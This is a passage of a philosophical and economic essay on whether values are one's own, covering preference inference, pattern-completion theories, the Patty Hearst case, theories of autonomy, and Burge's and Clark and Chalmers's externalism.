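Secrecy therefore separates Clara from the other two, and moving separates Ana from Berta:

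| | At home, neighbours hear | At home, in secret | New town, neighbours hear | New town, in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara fears disapproval | 40 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Ana dislikes breaking the local norm | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Berta has made 40 her standard | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Real cases are messier because researchers can rarely keep a choice secret. Postlewaite discusses a finding that men whose mothers worked are more likely to have wives who work. Growing up with a working mother may have made these men more comfortable with having a wife who works, which would be a deep preference. Or perhaps all men would rather have a wife at home, but these men mostly meet women who insist on working. A wife who takes a job is doing her husband a favour in the first case, whereas he is making a concession to her in the second. The couples might therefore bargain differently at home, and the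 women might respond differently to a change in wages.

He also describes a model he developed with Harold Cole and George Mailath, in which people seem to care about rank although nobody does. They want only to consume and to see their sons do well. Wealthy women marry wealthy men, so parents who save a little more help their son overtake his rivals and marry better. Parents therefore save more than they otherwise would, as if they wanted to be ahead of the neighbours. In a second society, a son inherits his father's rank, which decides whom he marries. Saving more can't raise a son's rank, so parents save less. An observer could easily describe the first society as competitive and thrifty and the second as easy-going, though people in both have the same deep preferences.

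A new tax that alters who is rich could quickly change reduced-form preferences about saving, but it probably wouldn't change what people enjoy. Economists who treat a concern for rank as a permanent taste will mispredict the effects of such a tax.

Some concern for rank may still be deep. Postlewaite reports an experiment by Bault, Coricelli and Rustichini in which people chose between lotteries and rated how they felt about the result. They seemed to feel worse about doing badly if they saw another player do well, even though the other player, whose choices came from a computer program, had no effect on what they could win. Postlewaite also admits that some choices don't fit the distinction. For example, it is hard to say whether he would like to burn down his employer's factory if nobody reacted.

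### People who don't always choose well

So far, Ana, Berta and Clara have always picked the option that gave them the most points. Real people get tired, miscount and give in to temptation, so what they do depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. They were writing about machines designed to infer what people want from their behaviour, but the result applies to any observer.

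They treat a person as a pair: a set of wants and a procedure that turns those wants into actions. Berta's offer of 40 fits a woman who wants to give at least 40 and chooses perfectly. It also fits a woman with the opposite wants who always picks the option she likes least, and a woman who wants nothing and follows the rule "offer 40". Watching her in more towns doesn't show which pair is right, because one can build the same three kinds of pair for any record of behaviour, however long.

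Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, fails too, because absurd pairs like these are about as short to write down as any explanation can be. The account we would think correct, in which Berta wants to be fair but makes the usual human mistakes, is likely to be much longer.

Some of these accounts are still more believable than others, despite this result. We reject the account in which the woman always does what she likes least because we know from our own case that people don't work like that. We couldn't have learned this from her offers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that no amount of observation can supply.

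Several assumptions of this kind would help with Berta. If we assume that people mostly get what they want when a choice is easy and familiar, we can rule out that she wants the opposite of what her choices suggest. If we treat regret as evidence of what people value, we can ask whether she would regret offering only 25. We can also decide in advance which influences count as mistakes, so that we don't conclude people have become more generous when they offer more after hearing a large number on the radio. To tell Berta from Ana, we can restrict the inputs to the utility function, leaving out where a person grew up. These assumptions are all reasonable, but an economist could reject any of them without contradicting any data.

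### People who complete patterns

Looking for a utility function at all may be a mistake. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose instead that people mostly do what seems appropriate in the situation. They call the mechanism "predictive pattern completion" and compare it to a language model, a program that continues a text with words likely to come next. A person takes in the situation, draws on what she remembers, and produces an action that fits the pattern.

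On this account, Berta offers 40 because, in her experience, that is what comes next when someone divides money. Suppose she remembers eight such occasions from her home town, all with offers of 40, and copies one remembered occasion at random each time she plays. After she has seen two offers of 25 in the new town, she will still offer 40 in 80 per cent of games. After she has seen 24, that share will fall to 25 per cent. An observer would see her slowly adopting the new town's ways, even though the model contains no tastes that could change.

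(This toy version is much cruder than the theory, but it shows how the two approaches could come apart. Berta would offer 40 on some days and 25 on others, whereas someone who maximises a function with *s* at 0.3 would offer 29.5 every time.)

Leibo and colleagues want to explain why standards of behaviour depend so much on context, why many are arbitrary, and why people follow them without thinking. Their account fits how people who know two cultures switch between habits of thought when reminded of one or the other. It also fits the behaviour of the Orma, who recognised a game as a village collection and played it accordingly. A utility function can describe such switches too, but it needs an extra input for each.

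Pattern completion has the same weakness as fixed tastes, though. Nearly any action fits some pattern in a person's past, so the theory rules nothing out unless it restricts which memories count. It also has to explain how someone, such as the first man on a street to let his wife work, might break with every pattern around him. Leibo and colleagues offer the model as a useful way of talking, without claiming that it describes what humans are really like. They ask readers to judge it by its usefulness, much as Stigler and Becker did with theirs.

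The theory explains conduct without mentioning what anyone values, but it need not support the epiphenomenal claim, because what a person remembers can include things about herself. If Berta thinks of herself as someone who doesn't cheat strangers, that thought is part of the situation she is completing, and she would act differently without it. Her value then helps to explain what she does, even though she never maximises anything.

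A recent simulation illustrates how wants could arise in this way. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) had language models play characters who bought food, gadgets and clothes in a market over five simulated days. In one version, the characters also went on first dates, where they talked and could see what the other was wearing. Demand and prices for handbags and watches from famous brands then rose sharply. Without the dates, prices stayed flat and the characters bought far fewer of these goods. The same thing happened with invented luxury goods, so the fame of real brands can't be the whole explanation.

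This is an illustration, not evidence about people, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people dressing up for dates. Using invented brands removes the models' learned associations with Rolex, but they can still reproduce patterns of showing off from that writing. Stigler and Becker could also explain the outcome without any change in tastes. If the characters wanted distinction all along, a handbag would be worth more to them once somebody was there to see it.

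### Judging a change in what someone wants

When several descriptions fit the same behaviour, the choice between them often doesn't matter for prediction, but it matters a great deal when we ask whether a group has done someone good or harm.

With a fixed utility function, it looks straightforward to tell whether a change left a person better off, because we can use the same tastes to score his life before and after. Stigler and Becker applied this even to heroin. They reasoned that if a user correctly foresaw what the drug would do to him and took it anyway, preventing him would have made him worse off. Such foresight is a demanding condition.

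Now suppose that society changes Berta's function. After some years in the new town, she comes to think that 25 is a decent offer, and 25 replaces 40 in her formula. By the standard she arrived with, offering 25 is worth 75 − 30 = 45 points and offering 40 is worth 60, so the change has cost her 15. By her new standard, offering 25 is worth 75 and offering 40 is still worth 60, so she has gained 15. The old Berta would say that the town has corrupted her, and the new one would say that it has freed her from a pointless scruple. There is no third Berta to decide between them. (The strangers she deals with get less money either way, which is a separate reason to mind.)

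The larger, fixed function, which treats her standard, *r*, as an input, gives us a neutral measure of her welfare only if we decide beforehand how good it is to be a person with one set of scruples rather than another. When *r* falls from 40 to 25, her score rises from 60 to 75, so she seems to be better off. If we add 3*r* to the formula, her score instead falls from 180 to 150, and she seems to be worse off. She makes the same offers under either formula, because she doesn't choose *r* when she divides the coins, so we can't tell from her offers which formula is right.

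Parents make decisions of this kind all the time. *Preferences as Human Capital*, which discusses economic models of how values pass from one generation to the next, distinguishes parents who judge their child's life by their own values from parents who choose whatever preferences will make the child best off. Before she changed her mind, Berta might have taught a daughter that 40 coins is the least one can decently give. A mother who cared only about her daughter's score in the original formula would teach her that giving nothing is fine, since a woman with no scruples keeps all 100 coins and never feels bad. Many people would think the second mother had brought her daughter up badly.

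## Values instilled by others and the case of Patricia Hearst

Parents shape a child's values without her permission. Most people consider those values no less hers as a result, but they tend to feel differently about values instilled by kidnappers.

According to *Patty Hearst Trial (1976)*, three armed members of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA) burst into the flat in Berkeley, California, that Patricia Hearst shared with her fiancé on the evening of 4 February 1974. They carried her out in her nightgown and forced her into the boot of a car. Hearst was a granddaughter of the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. The SLA demanded that her family show good faith by giving $70 worth of food to every needy person in California. Her father offered $2 million worth, and another $4 million worth after her safe release.

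The encyclopedia article *Patty Hearst Trial* recounts that two months later, Hearst announced on a tape that she had joined the SLA and taken the name "Tania". Her parents replied that she had made all her tapes under duress. On 15 April, a security camera filmed her holding an assault rifle while the group robbed a San Francisco bank. About a month later, she was in a truck outside a Los Angeles sports shop while two other members, William and Emily Harris, were inside. When a clerk saw William Harris shoplifting and tried to arrest him, Hearst fired an automatic rifle, according to CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. Hearst*.

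The authorities arrested her in 1975. At her trial for the bank robbery, she argued that the others had forced her to take part, and her defence also centred on brainwashing, as EBSCO's *Kidnapped Heir Patty Hearst Helps Rob a Bank* reports. In *United States v. Hearst*, Judge Carter (1976) refused the government's request to bar psychiatrists from testifying about her state of mind. The jury convicted her of armed bank robbery and of using a firearm to commit a felony. President Jimmy Carter commuted her sentence in 1979, and President Bill Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

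The two lines of defence don't fit together well. If Hearst robbed the bank because she feared for her life, her values needn't have changed. She would then be like Clara, who gave away 40 coins only because she feared her neighbours, though Hearst faced a far worse threat. Her parents took this view of the tapes. The other defence, coercive persuasion (the formal name for brainwashing), is that captors can change what a prisoner wants by isolating her, frightening her and controlling what she hears. If that happened, Hearst may have meant every word she said, and was more like Berta, who had made a standard her own.

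Hearst fired the shots in Los Angeles when the Harrises had left her outside unguarded, which counts somewhat against duress. Persuasion would explain the shots, but fear can also last when no guard is present. Under Bowles's test, an internalised value must persist after the person leaves the group. The group's values may not have persisted in Hearst, since she was disowning the robbery by the time of her trial, but a defendant has good reason to do that whatever she values.

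If Hearst did come to share the values of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA), she hadn't chosen them freely, but she hadn't chosen the values of her rich newspaper family either. Like the SLA, her parents started shaping her values when she was unable to resist, decided whom she met and rewarded the opinions they liked. So if her parents' values were her own and the SLA's weren't, the reason can't just be that other people instilled the SLA's values in her.

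Philosophers have looked for the reason in invented cases where nobody uses force. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. The boy goes everywhere with his father, admires him and grows up to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes.

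The other case is Thomas Hill's "deferential wife", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. He doesn't defer to her about anything in return, so she isn't trading favours. She rarely forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

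### Wanting to have the desire

For Harry Frankfurt, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how her desires fit together now. People have desires about things, such as a cigarette, and also higher-order desires about which of their desires to act on. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has a higher-order desire that conflicts with his craving. Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly identifies with it at this higher level.

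This view is attractive partly because it explains why a kleptomaniac's urge to steal can seem alien to her even though it comes from inside her head, as Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) point out in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*. It also doesn't require people to have created themselves. A sense of duty that a daughter learned from her village is her own if she is glad to have it.

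On this account, JoJo's cruelty is his own, since he wants to be cruel and approves of wanting it. The deferential wife's deference is hers too. The philosopher Andrea Westlund observes that this wife is remarkable for how little ambivalence she feels. Hearst's desire was her own if she was glad to be someone who robs banks for a revolution, but not if she acted from fear and hated it, and only she could know which was true.

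But suppose that her captors gave her both the desire to rob the bank and the higher-order desire to act on it. We could test whether the higher-order desire is really hers by asking whether she endorses it at a still higher level, but they may have instilled that endorsement too. Either the levels continue forever, or they stop at a desire that she doesn't endorse at any higher level, and it is hard to see why that desire should make the others hers.

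Wholeheartedness might stop this regress, because someone with no doubts left has no reason to go up another level. But skilful indoctrination leaves fewer doubts than clumsy indoctrination, so by this test, the better Hearst's captors did their work, the more clearly their values would be hers. Critics make the same point with a hypnotist who implants a complete set of desires, including the higher-order ones. Frankfurt was willing to accept that it doesn't matter how a person came to have her desires, but most people take such cases as a reason to look at the history of those desires.

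### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. In his 1991 version, the desire is her own if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be competent to reflect on that development. In his 2009 version, she must be able to reflect critically on how she came to have the desire without feeling alienated from it. She would feel alienated if she judged the desire to be bad or reacted to it with a negative emotion.

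This gives a reason to treat kidnappers and parents differently. A young woman would resist if she learned that armed strangers were going to hold her until she agreed with them. If she learned exactly how her parents had formed her opinions, she might wince at some of it without wanting to undo it.

The later version has a problem, though, because its result depends on when the person looks back. In May 1974, Tania might have seen the kidnapping as brutal but worthwhile, because it had shown her how the poor live. In court two years later, Hearst would presumably have seen it with horror. The same desire would then pass in 1974 and fail in 1976. Berta's change of standard raised the same problem.

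JoJo passes the test because he adored his father as a boy and would have seen nothing to resist. The wife probably passes too. If she learned early that good wives defer, she would approve of having been taught this.

Paul Benson objects to Christman's account with a more ordinary example. An 18-year-old student has many friends and does well in her studies, but she feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She believes her worth depends on her appearance, and she holds this belief so deeply that she wouldn't have resisted acquiring it even if she had watched it form. Many feminist philosophers think this belief isn't truly her own, but Christman's test can't explain why.

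The regress returns in another form here, because the standards a person uses to decide whether a process is worth resisting also came from other people. An adult convert can at least judge the process by her older standards, but a small child has hardly any. The earlier the teaching starts, the more easily it passes Christman's test. The test therefore distinguishes a kidnapper from a parent, but it does not easily distinguish a good parent from JoJo's father.

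### The ability to recognise what is right

Wolf thinks the search for a self-made self is a mistake. Everyone has values they couldn't help acquiring, and this doesn't stop most people from being responsible for what they do. She thinks responsibility depends on sanity, by which she means the ability to tell right from wrong and to see the world as it is. JoJo meets Frankfurt's condition, but his upbringing destroyed this ability, so he isn't responsible for what he does. She says much the same of some slaveholders and male chauvinists, whose societies gave them mistaken values that they couldn't help having.

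The deferential wife may be in a similar position, if she learned from such a society that her interests count for less and can no longer see otherwise. Hearst presumably knew before her capture that robbing banks is wrong. The question is whether two months of captivity took away her ability to see this, or whether she could still see it and ignored it. Under Wolf's condition, a belief's content can also matter. If Hearst learned from her captors that many Californians couldn't afford enough food, and this was true, that belief could be hers in a way that enthusiasm for armed robbery wasn't.

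This would end the regress, since a person who can check her standards against the facts doesn't need an endless series of them. But it works only if there are facts about right and wrong, and if people can recognise them without relying entirely on what their upbringing taught them to see. JoJo thinks he can recognise them perfectly well. Faraci and Shoemaker object that Wolf's view makes moral facts too much like physical objects that any sane person can see. They also argue that even if JoJo doesn't know that cruelty is wrong, he may still be able to learn it.

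Researchers tested whether people share Wolf's reaction to JoJo. They gave each of three stories to a different group of 30 students at an American university and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). When the story said nothing about his childhood, the average was 5.8. When it described his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world, the average fell to 4.77, but no student chose 1. In the third story, JoJo had the same upbringing but also spent a year abroad, where he saw leaders who treated their people well, before he went home to torture his own. The average was 4.93, which doesn't differ reliably from 4.77.

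These are small samples of students, and a majority can be wrong about blame. Still, Wolf's argument relies on readers agreeing that JoJo isn't responsible, and these readers mostly didn't. They seem to have treated his upbringing as a reason to blame him somewhat less. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that actions can belong to a person to a greater or lesser degree, which seems more plausible than a sharp line. (Blame and ownership are also different things. One could think that JoJo's cruelty is entirely his own and still excuse him for it.)

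### Control over one's life

The accounts so far all concern what happens in a person's mind. Feminist philosophers, including Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited a collection of essays called *Relational Autonomy* in 2000, have drawn attention to the relationships around her. On the weaker view, parents, teachers and friends help or hinder the growth of the skills that she needs to run her own life. On the stronger view, suitable social conditions are part of what being autonomous *is*. (This is a claim about autonomy, and it leaves open whether social relations are also part of a value itself.)

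Marina Oshana holds the stronger view that autonomous people have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives. She says the deferential wife lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, whatever she may want. A newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison can be autonomous, because he now controls his life. Hearst was not autonomous while her captors controlled where she went and what she ate, even if she had come to love them. JoJo, oddly, does well by this standard once he is in power, since he has more control over his life than anyone else in the country.

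Oshana avoids the regress because her condition concerns a person's circumstances and doesn't require anyone's endorsement. But for the same reason, it doesn't settle whether Hearst's values were her own. A prisoner can keep her own convictions through thirty years in a cell, and JoJo's freedom to do as he likes doesn't show whose values he is acting on.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, raises a more political objection. People usually appeal to autonomy to stop others from making decisions for them. If oppression reduces women's autonomy, oppressed women have a weaker claim to make their own decisions than their oppressors do. A feminist theory designed to expose domination would then help justify more of it. Oshana could reply that the remedy is to change the circumstances rather than overrule the women, but she would need a principle other than autonomy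 to explain why nobody may overrule them.

Westlund's own account avoids some of these difficulties. She holds that a person is autonomous if she is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Westlund compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place, and counts as autonomous only the one who is willing to consider and answer criticism, even if she remains unconvinced. The deferential wife would probably not count as autonomous, because if someone asked her to justify her life, she would give her husband's reasons. Neither would JoJo if, as Faraci and Shoemaker imagine, he met moral criticism with puzzled disdain.

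| Account | Hearst in the bank | JoJo | Deferential wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted endorsement | Hers if she meant it | His | Hers |
| Christman: no resistance to the history | Not hers, judged by who she was before | His | Probably hers |
| Wolf: ability to recognise what is right | Depends on whether she kept the ability | Not responsible | Depends on whether she can see herself as an equal |
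| Oshana: control over one's life | Not autonomous | Autonomous once in power | Not autonomous |
| Westlund: readiness to answer to critics | Depends on how she would respond | Probably not autonomous | Not autonomous |

Mackenzie suggests that such accounts describe different dimensions of autonomy: the opportunities a person has, her skill in governing herself, and whether she regards herself as entitled to do so. That would explain much of the disagreement in the table, although it leaves open whether someone who has only one of these is autonomous.

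Westlund's condition seems the most useful for separating captors from parents. A good parent teaches a child values and also teaches her to question them, so she can later give them up. Captors who want a loyal soldier have good reason to prevent this. The child's willingness to listen to criticism also came from her upbringing, but it lets her consider reasons her parents never thought of, so they don't control what she ends up valuing. By this measure, the difference between parents and captors is one of degree, and some parents are closer to captors than they may realize.

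The condition can fail, because some indoctrinated people argue very well. Benson's student could probably defend confidently the beauty standards that make her unhappy. What matters is whether a good objection could ever change her mind, and one can't always tell this from a conversation.

### The fox and the grapes

Circumstances can instil a value without help from other people. In the fable that Jon Elster used to explain adaptive preferences, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he didn't want them anyway, though he has learned nothing new about them. Elster describes an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. If the fox turned down grapes because they had once made him sick, his preference wouldn't be adaptive in this sense, because he would have learned it from experience.

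Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to poor working women in India who stay with husbands who beat them. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes first, a woman who has seen such marriages all her life may never have expected anything else. Nussbaum concludes that a government can't find out how well women are doing just by asking whether they are satisfied. By that measure, it could improve their lives by lowering their expectations.

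That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that such women can't judge their own interests. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty and social standing that these practices signify, and part of their income comes from a shrine that attracts visitors because of the women's visible purity. Narayan objects to treating them as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", since they have weighed a bad set of options and made a choice.

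She proposes counting a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult, without serious cognitive or emotional impairments, and nobody is literally coercing her. By that standard, the Pirzadi women and the deferential wife are autonomous, while Hearst, at least at the beginning, was not. This is a good rule for limiting what the state may forbid, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a value is one's own, since almost everything people learn without threats meets it.

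Khader gives the example of Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and avoids sounding aggressive. This helps her career, but it also reinforces the expectation that women like her should do these things. If she refuses, she bears the consequences herself. An outsider who says that Lydia has absorbed her oppressors' values may be insulting someone who understands her situation better than he does. In Postlewaite's terms, Lydia's liking for straight hair may be a reduced-form preference, which would disappear if her clients stopped caring, and her deeper values may not have changed.

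Others reply that merely saying someone lacks autonomy isn't disrespectful, and the charge of insult has limits. Hill specifies that the deferential wife in his example isn't bargaining. Lydia would presumably stop straightening her hair if it no longer helped her, but the wife would keep deferring to her husband even if he begged her to stop. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned perfectly might not help. Susan Babbitt argues that she would still choose deference, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is.

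### The self that people think they would lose

Babbitt's argument raises the question of what this wife would lose if she changed. In *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) report evidence against the popular idea that a person's true self is what remains after taking away everything she shares with the people around her, though they did not set out to test that idea directly.

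In three online studies, they asked American adults to imagine a pill that changed one thing about a person and left everything else the same. People rated how much the person would change on a scale from 0 (the same person as before) to 100 (completely different). Some of the changes concerned moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as whether murder is wrong, and others concerned controversial ones, such as whether abortion is wrong. The rest concerned memories and preferences, such as a favourite colour. These are the average ratings:

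| What the pill changes | 103 people, about themselves | 266 people, about themselves or a stranger | 115 people, about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Controversial moral beliefs | 35 | 41 | 32 |
| Memories | 36 | 40 | not asked |
| Preferences | 28 | 33 | not asked |

People thought that they would change most if they lost a belief that they share with almost everyone, such as the belief that murder is wrong. If they thought that their true selves were whatever distinguished them from others, they should have given the highest ratings to their own memories or to beliefs that divide their society.

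Heiphetz and colleagues think relationships explain the difference. The more people expected a changed belief to affect their relationships, the more they expected it to change them as people. When the researchers controlled for this expectation, the gap between shared and controversial beliefs fell from 17 points to about 8. But the gap fell almost as far, to about 10, when they controlled instead for how important people considered each belief. When they controlled for both, importance was no longer a reliable predictor. This favours the relationship explanation, though less decisively than they suggest.

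A simpler explanation is that part of the gap may also reflect how bad the new belief would be, rather than how widely people share the old one. Someone who changes her mind about murder becomes dangerous, but millions of decent people are on each side of the abortion debate. The researchers didn't say which way the beliefs would change, and they acknowledge that people may react differently to a change for the worse.

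These studies show what some Americans think a self is, and those Americans might be mistaken. The studies also concern how much a person changes, and Hearst could have changed enormously while her new values were still her own. But the findings fit her parents' reaction to the tape. Their daughter had apparently given up a belief she shared with nearly everyone she knew, along with all the people she shared it with, and they refused to believe it was really her speaking.

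## Burge's patient, Otto's notebook and whether society is part of a value

Hearst's kidnappers cut her off from nearly everyone who shared her old beliefs. If those people were only the source of her beliefs, she could have kept the beliefs without them. But according to the constitutive claim, a person's relations with others are part of what her values are, so losing those relations could change her values. The philosopher Tyler Burge famously argued for a claim of this kind with an example about a sore thigh.

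### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagines a patient who believes, correctly, that he has had arthritis for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

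Burge then imagines that the same man had grown up in a community where doctors and dictionary-makers also use the word "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Until he speaks to his doctor, his diseases, pains and nerve impulses are exactly the same, and so are the words he has heard and spoken. But in this community "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it. Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis, and that he is expressing a different belief when he says he has "arthritis" in his thigh.

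The two cases differ only in the people around the patient, yet this changes what he thinks. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* states the conclusion in terms of "supervenience". One kind of state supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. According to Burge, the content of a person's beliefs and desires does not supervene on her physical state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this view social externalism.

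The patient accepted the doctor's correction because he wanted to use the word "arthritis" as people who know more about it do. If he had simply had his own concept of arthritis, which covered thighs, his belief would have been true all along, and he should have told the doctor, "That isn't what I mean."

Many people defer to others about values too. Suppose a young man in a mountain village wants above all to live with honour. He keeps his word, pays his debts, and believes that honour also requires him to fight a man who has insulted his cousin. An elder tells him that a man must defend his parents, brothers and sisters, but not his cousins, and he goes home relieved. Now suppose he had led the same life in a village whose elders had always counted cousins. Until he asks, he has the same feelings and uses the same words in either village. Yet he values something different in the second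 village, because honour there requires the fight.

The comparison with arthritis is imperfect, because people argue about what honour is in a way that patients don't argue about the definition of arthritis. If a woman in the village says that real honour means forgiving an insult, she seems to be criticising her neighbours, not misusing a word, and she may be right. Another woman may value chastity and hear from her priest that it forbids widows to remarry. If she answers that she only ever meant being faithful to a living husband, the priest's definition is not part of her value. Burge's argument therefore applies to values only to the extent that people let others decide what their values require.

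Even when people do defer, others may determine what a value is about but not how strongly a person holds it. In either village, the young man would give up the same amount of money and run the same risks for what he calls honour, and he would get the same scores on Schwartz's questionnaire. Seymour (1992), in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, similarly argues that Burge's example affects how we attribute attitudes to people, but not the contents of thought as cognitive psychologists classify them.

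This reply seems right. The young man's neighbours surely influence how much he cares about honour by praising brave men and mocking cowards, but that makes them a cause of his value's strength, not part of the value itself.

### Otto and his notebook

The young man behaves the same way in both villages until he speaks to an elder, so it is hard to see how the local meaning of "honour" could explain anything he does before then. Clark and Chalmers (1998) mention a common complaint of this kind against Burge in *The Extended Mind* and offer a different argument that avoids it.

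Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, whose body is identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, so in this case a difference outside the body changes what a person does.

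The general idea is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere. Players of the computer game Tetris, for example, have to decide whether falling shapes will fit into gaps. They often turn a shape on the screen to find out, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Turning it in the mind takes about one second.

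Only some of the things a person uses become part of her mind in this way. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure only whether the last condition is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why another person couldn't play the role that the notebook plays for Otto. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might play that role for the other. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, which they suggest could even be a case of "extended desire".

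Liking a certain soup is very different from holding a value, though, and Otto's desire to see the exhibition isn't in his notebook. Suppose he had also written "I don't eat meat, because killing animals is wrong", and had since forgotten it. If he reads this in a restaurant, finds that he still cares and orders lentils, the notebook has preserved a value for him much as it preserved the address. If he no longer cares and orders steak, it has preserved only a record of a value he used to have.

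A spouse is a harder case. Suppose a husband can never work out what is fair, so he always asks his wife and accepts her answer. He can consult her as easily as Otto consults his notebook, but she forms new opinions, while the notebook contains only what Otto once accepted. If she decides one night that they should leave more money to the poorer of their two sons, it would be strange to say that her husband's value changed while he slept, and more natural to say that she has a new opinion, which he will adopt when he hears it. She therefore influences his values rather than storing them.

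Adults also rarely accept one another's word automatically. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa quote a later version of Clark's conditions, which contrasts information a person accepts more or less automatically with other people's opinions. Most congregations would fail the condition of automatic acceptance, because their members disagree and argue with the sermon. Congregations also meet too rarely to be available whenever a member has to make a decision.

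Hill's deferential wife fits the conditions much better, since she accepts her husband's judgments without question. But this deference is also why many philosophers doubt that her values are her own, so it would be odd to treat it as a reason to say that they extend into his mind.

### Whether being connected makes something a part

Adams and Aizawa reject the whole approach. They joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this reasoning the "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to one. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

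Adams and Aizawa argue that we need to know what makes a process cognitive to decide what belongs to a mind. They propose that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't come from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, and the words in Otto's notebook also depend on conventions, but a thought can be about a tree without anyone's agreement. They add that brains process information differently from tools. They admit that psychologists have no well-established theory of what cognition is, and they present their own view as an empirical claim that could turn out to be wrong.

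In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replied that much of this dispute was a miscommunication. He and Chalmers had argued that the notebook's entries guide Otto as beliefs guide other people, and that whatever guides a person in this way is a belief. They had not argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind merely because he carries it. A rock that Otto always carried and trusted would not guide him in this way, because he couldn't look up an address on it. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against Adams and Aizawa. The charge of bad logic seems to fail, but people can still reasonably disagree about whether guiding someone's actions is enough to make an entry a belief.

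The objection changes when the thing outside the head is another person. Unlike a pencil, a wife can think, and her thoughts have whatever kind of content Adams and Aizawa require. The objection is now that her thinking may never be part of her husband's.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher hold that cognition spreads across a closely coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meaning of what it does. Some congregations may come close to meeting this condition. Suppose that one has promised to shelter a refugee family, and that its members remind each other of the promise, argue about what it covers and apologise together when they fall short. It then makes sense to say that the congregation is committed to hospitality, but any one member may share that commitment wholeheartedly, grudgingly or not at all.

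Adams and Aizawa also argue that although nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, this is a fact about the history of the images and not about what gives them their content. Similarly, nobody could value marital fidelity in a world without marriage, but marriage might still be only part of the history of that value. Burge's example is harder to dismiss this way, because exactly the same things have happened to the patient in both communities.

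### Selves made by communities

Some of the best-known claims about society and the self are definite enough to assess, although Burge complained that philosophers who discussed social influences on the mind tended to be obscure, metaphorical or trite.

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, argued in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) that there are "social facts", ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside the individual and constrain him. A man's language and his duties as a brother existed before he was born, and he feels their force when he tries to resist them. Durkheim distinguished a social fact from the forms it takes in individuals. So the village's custom of caring for the old can exist outside the daughter, while her own sense of duty is hers and differs a little from her cousins'. His definition fits norms better than values, and it doesn't imply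 that her value is outside her.

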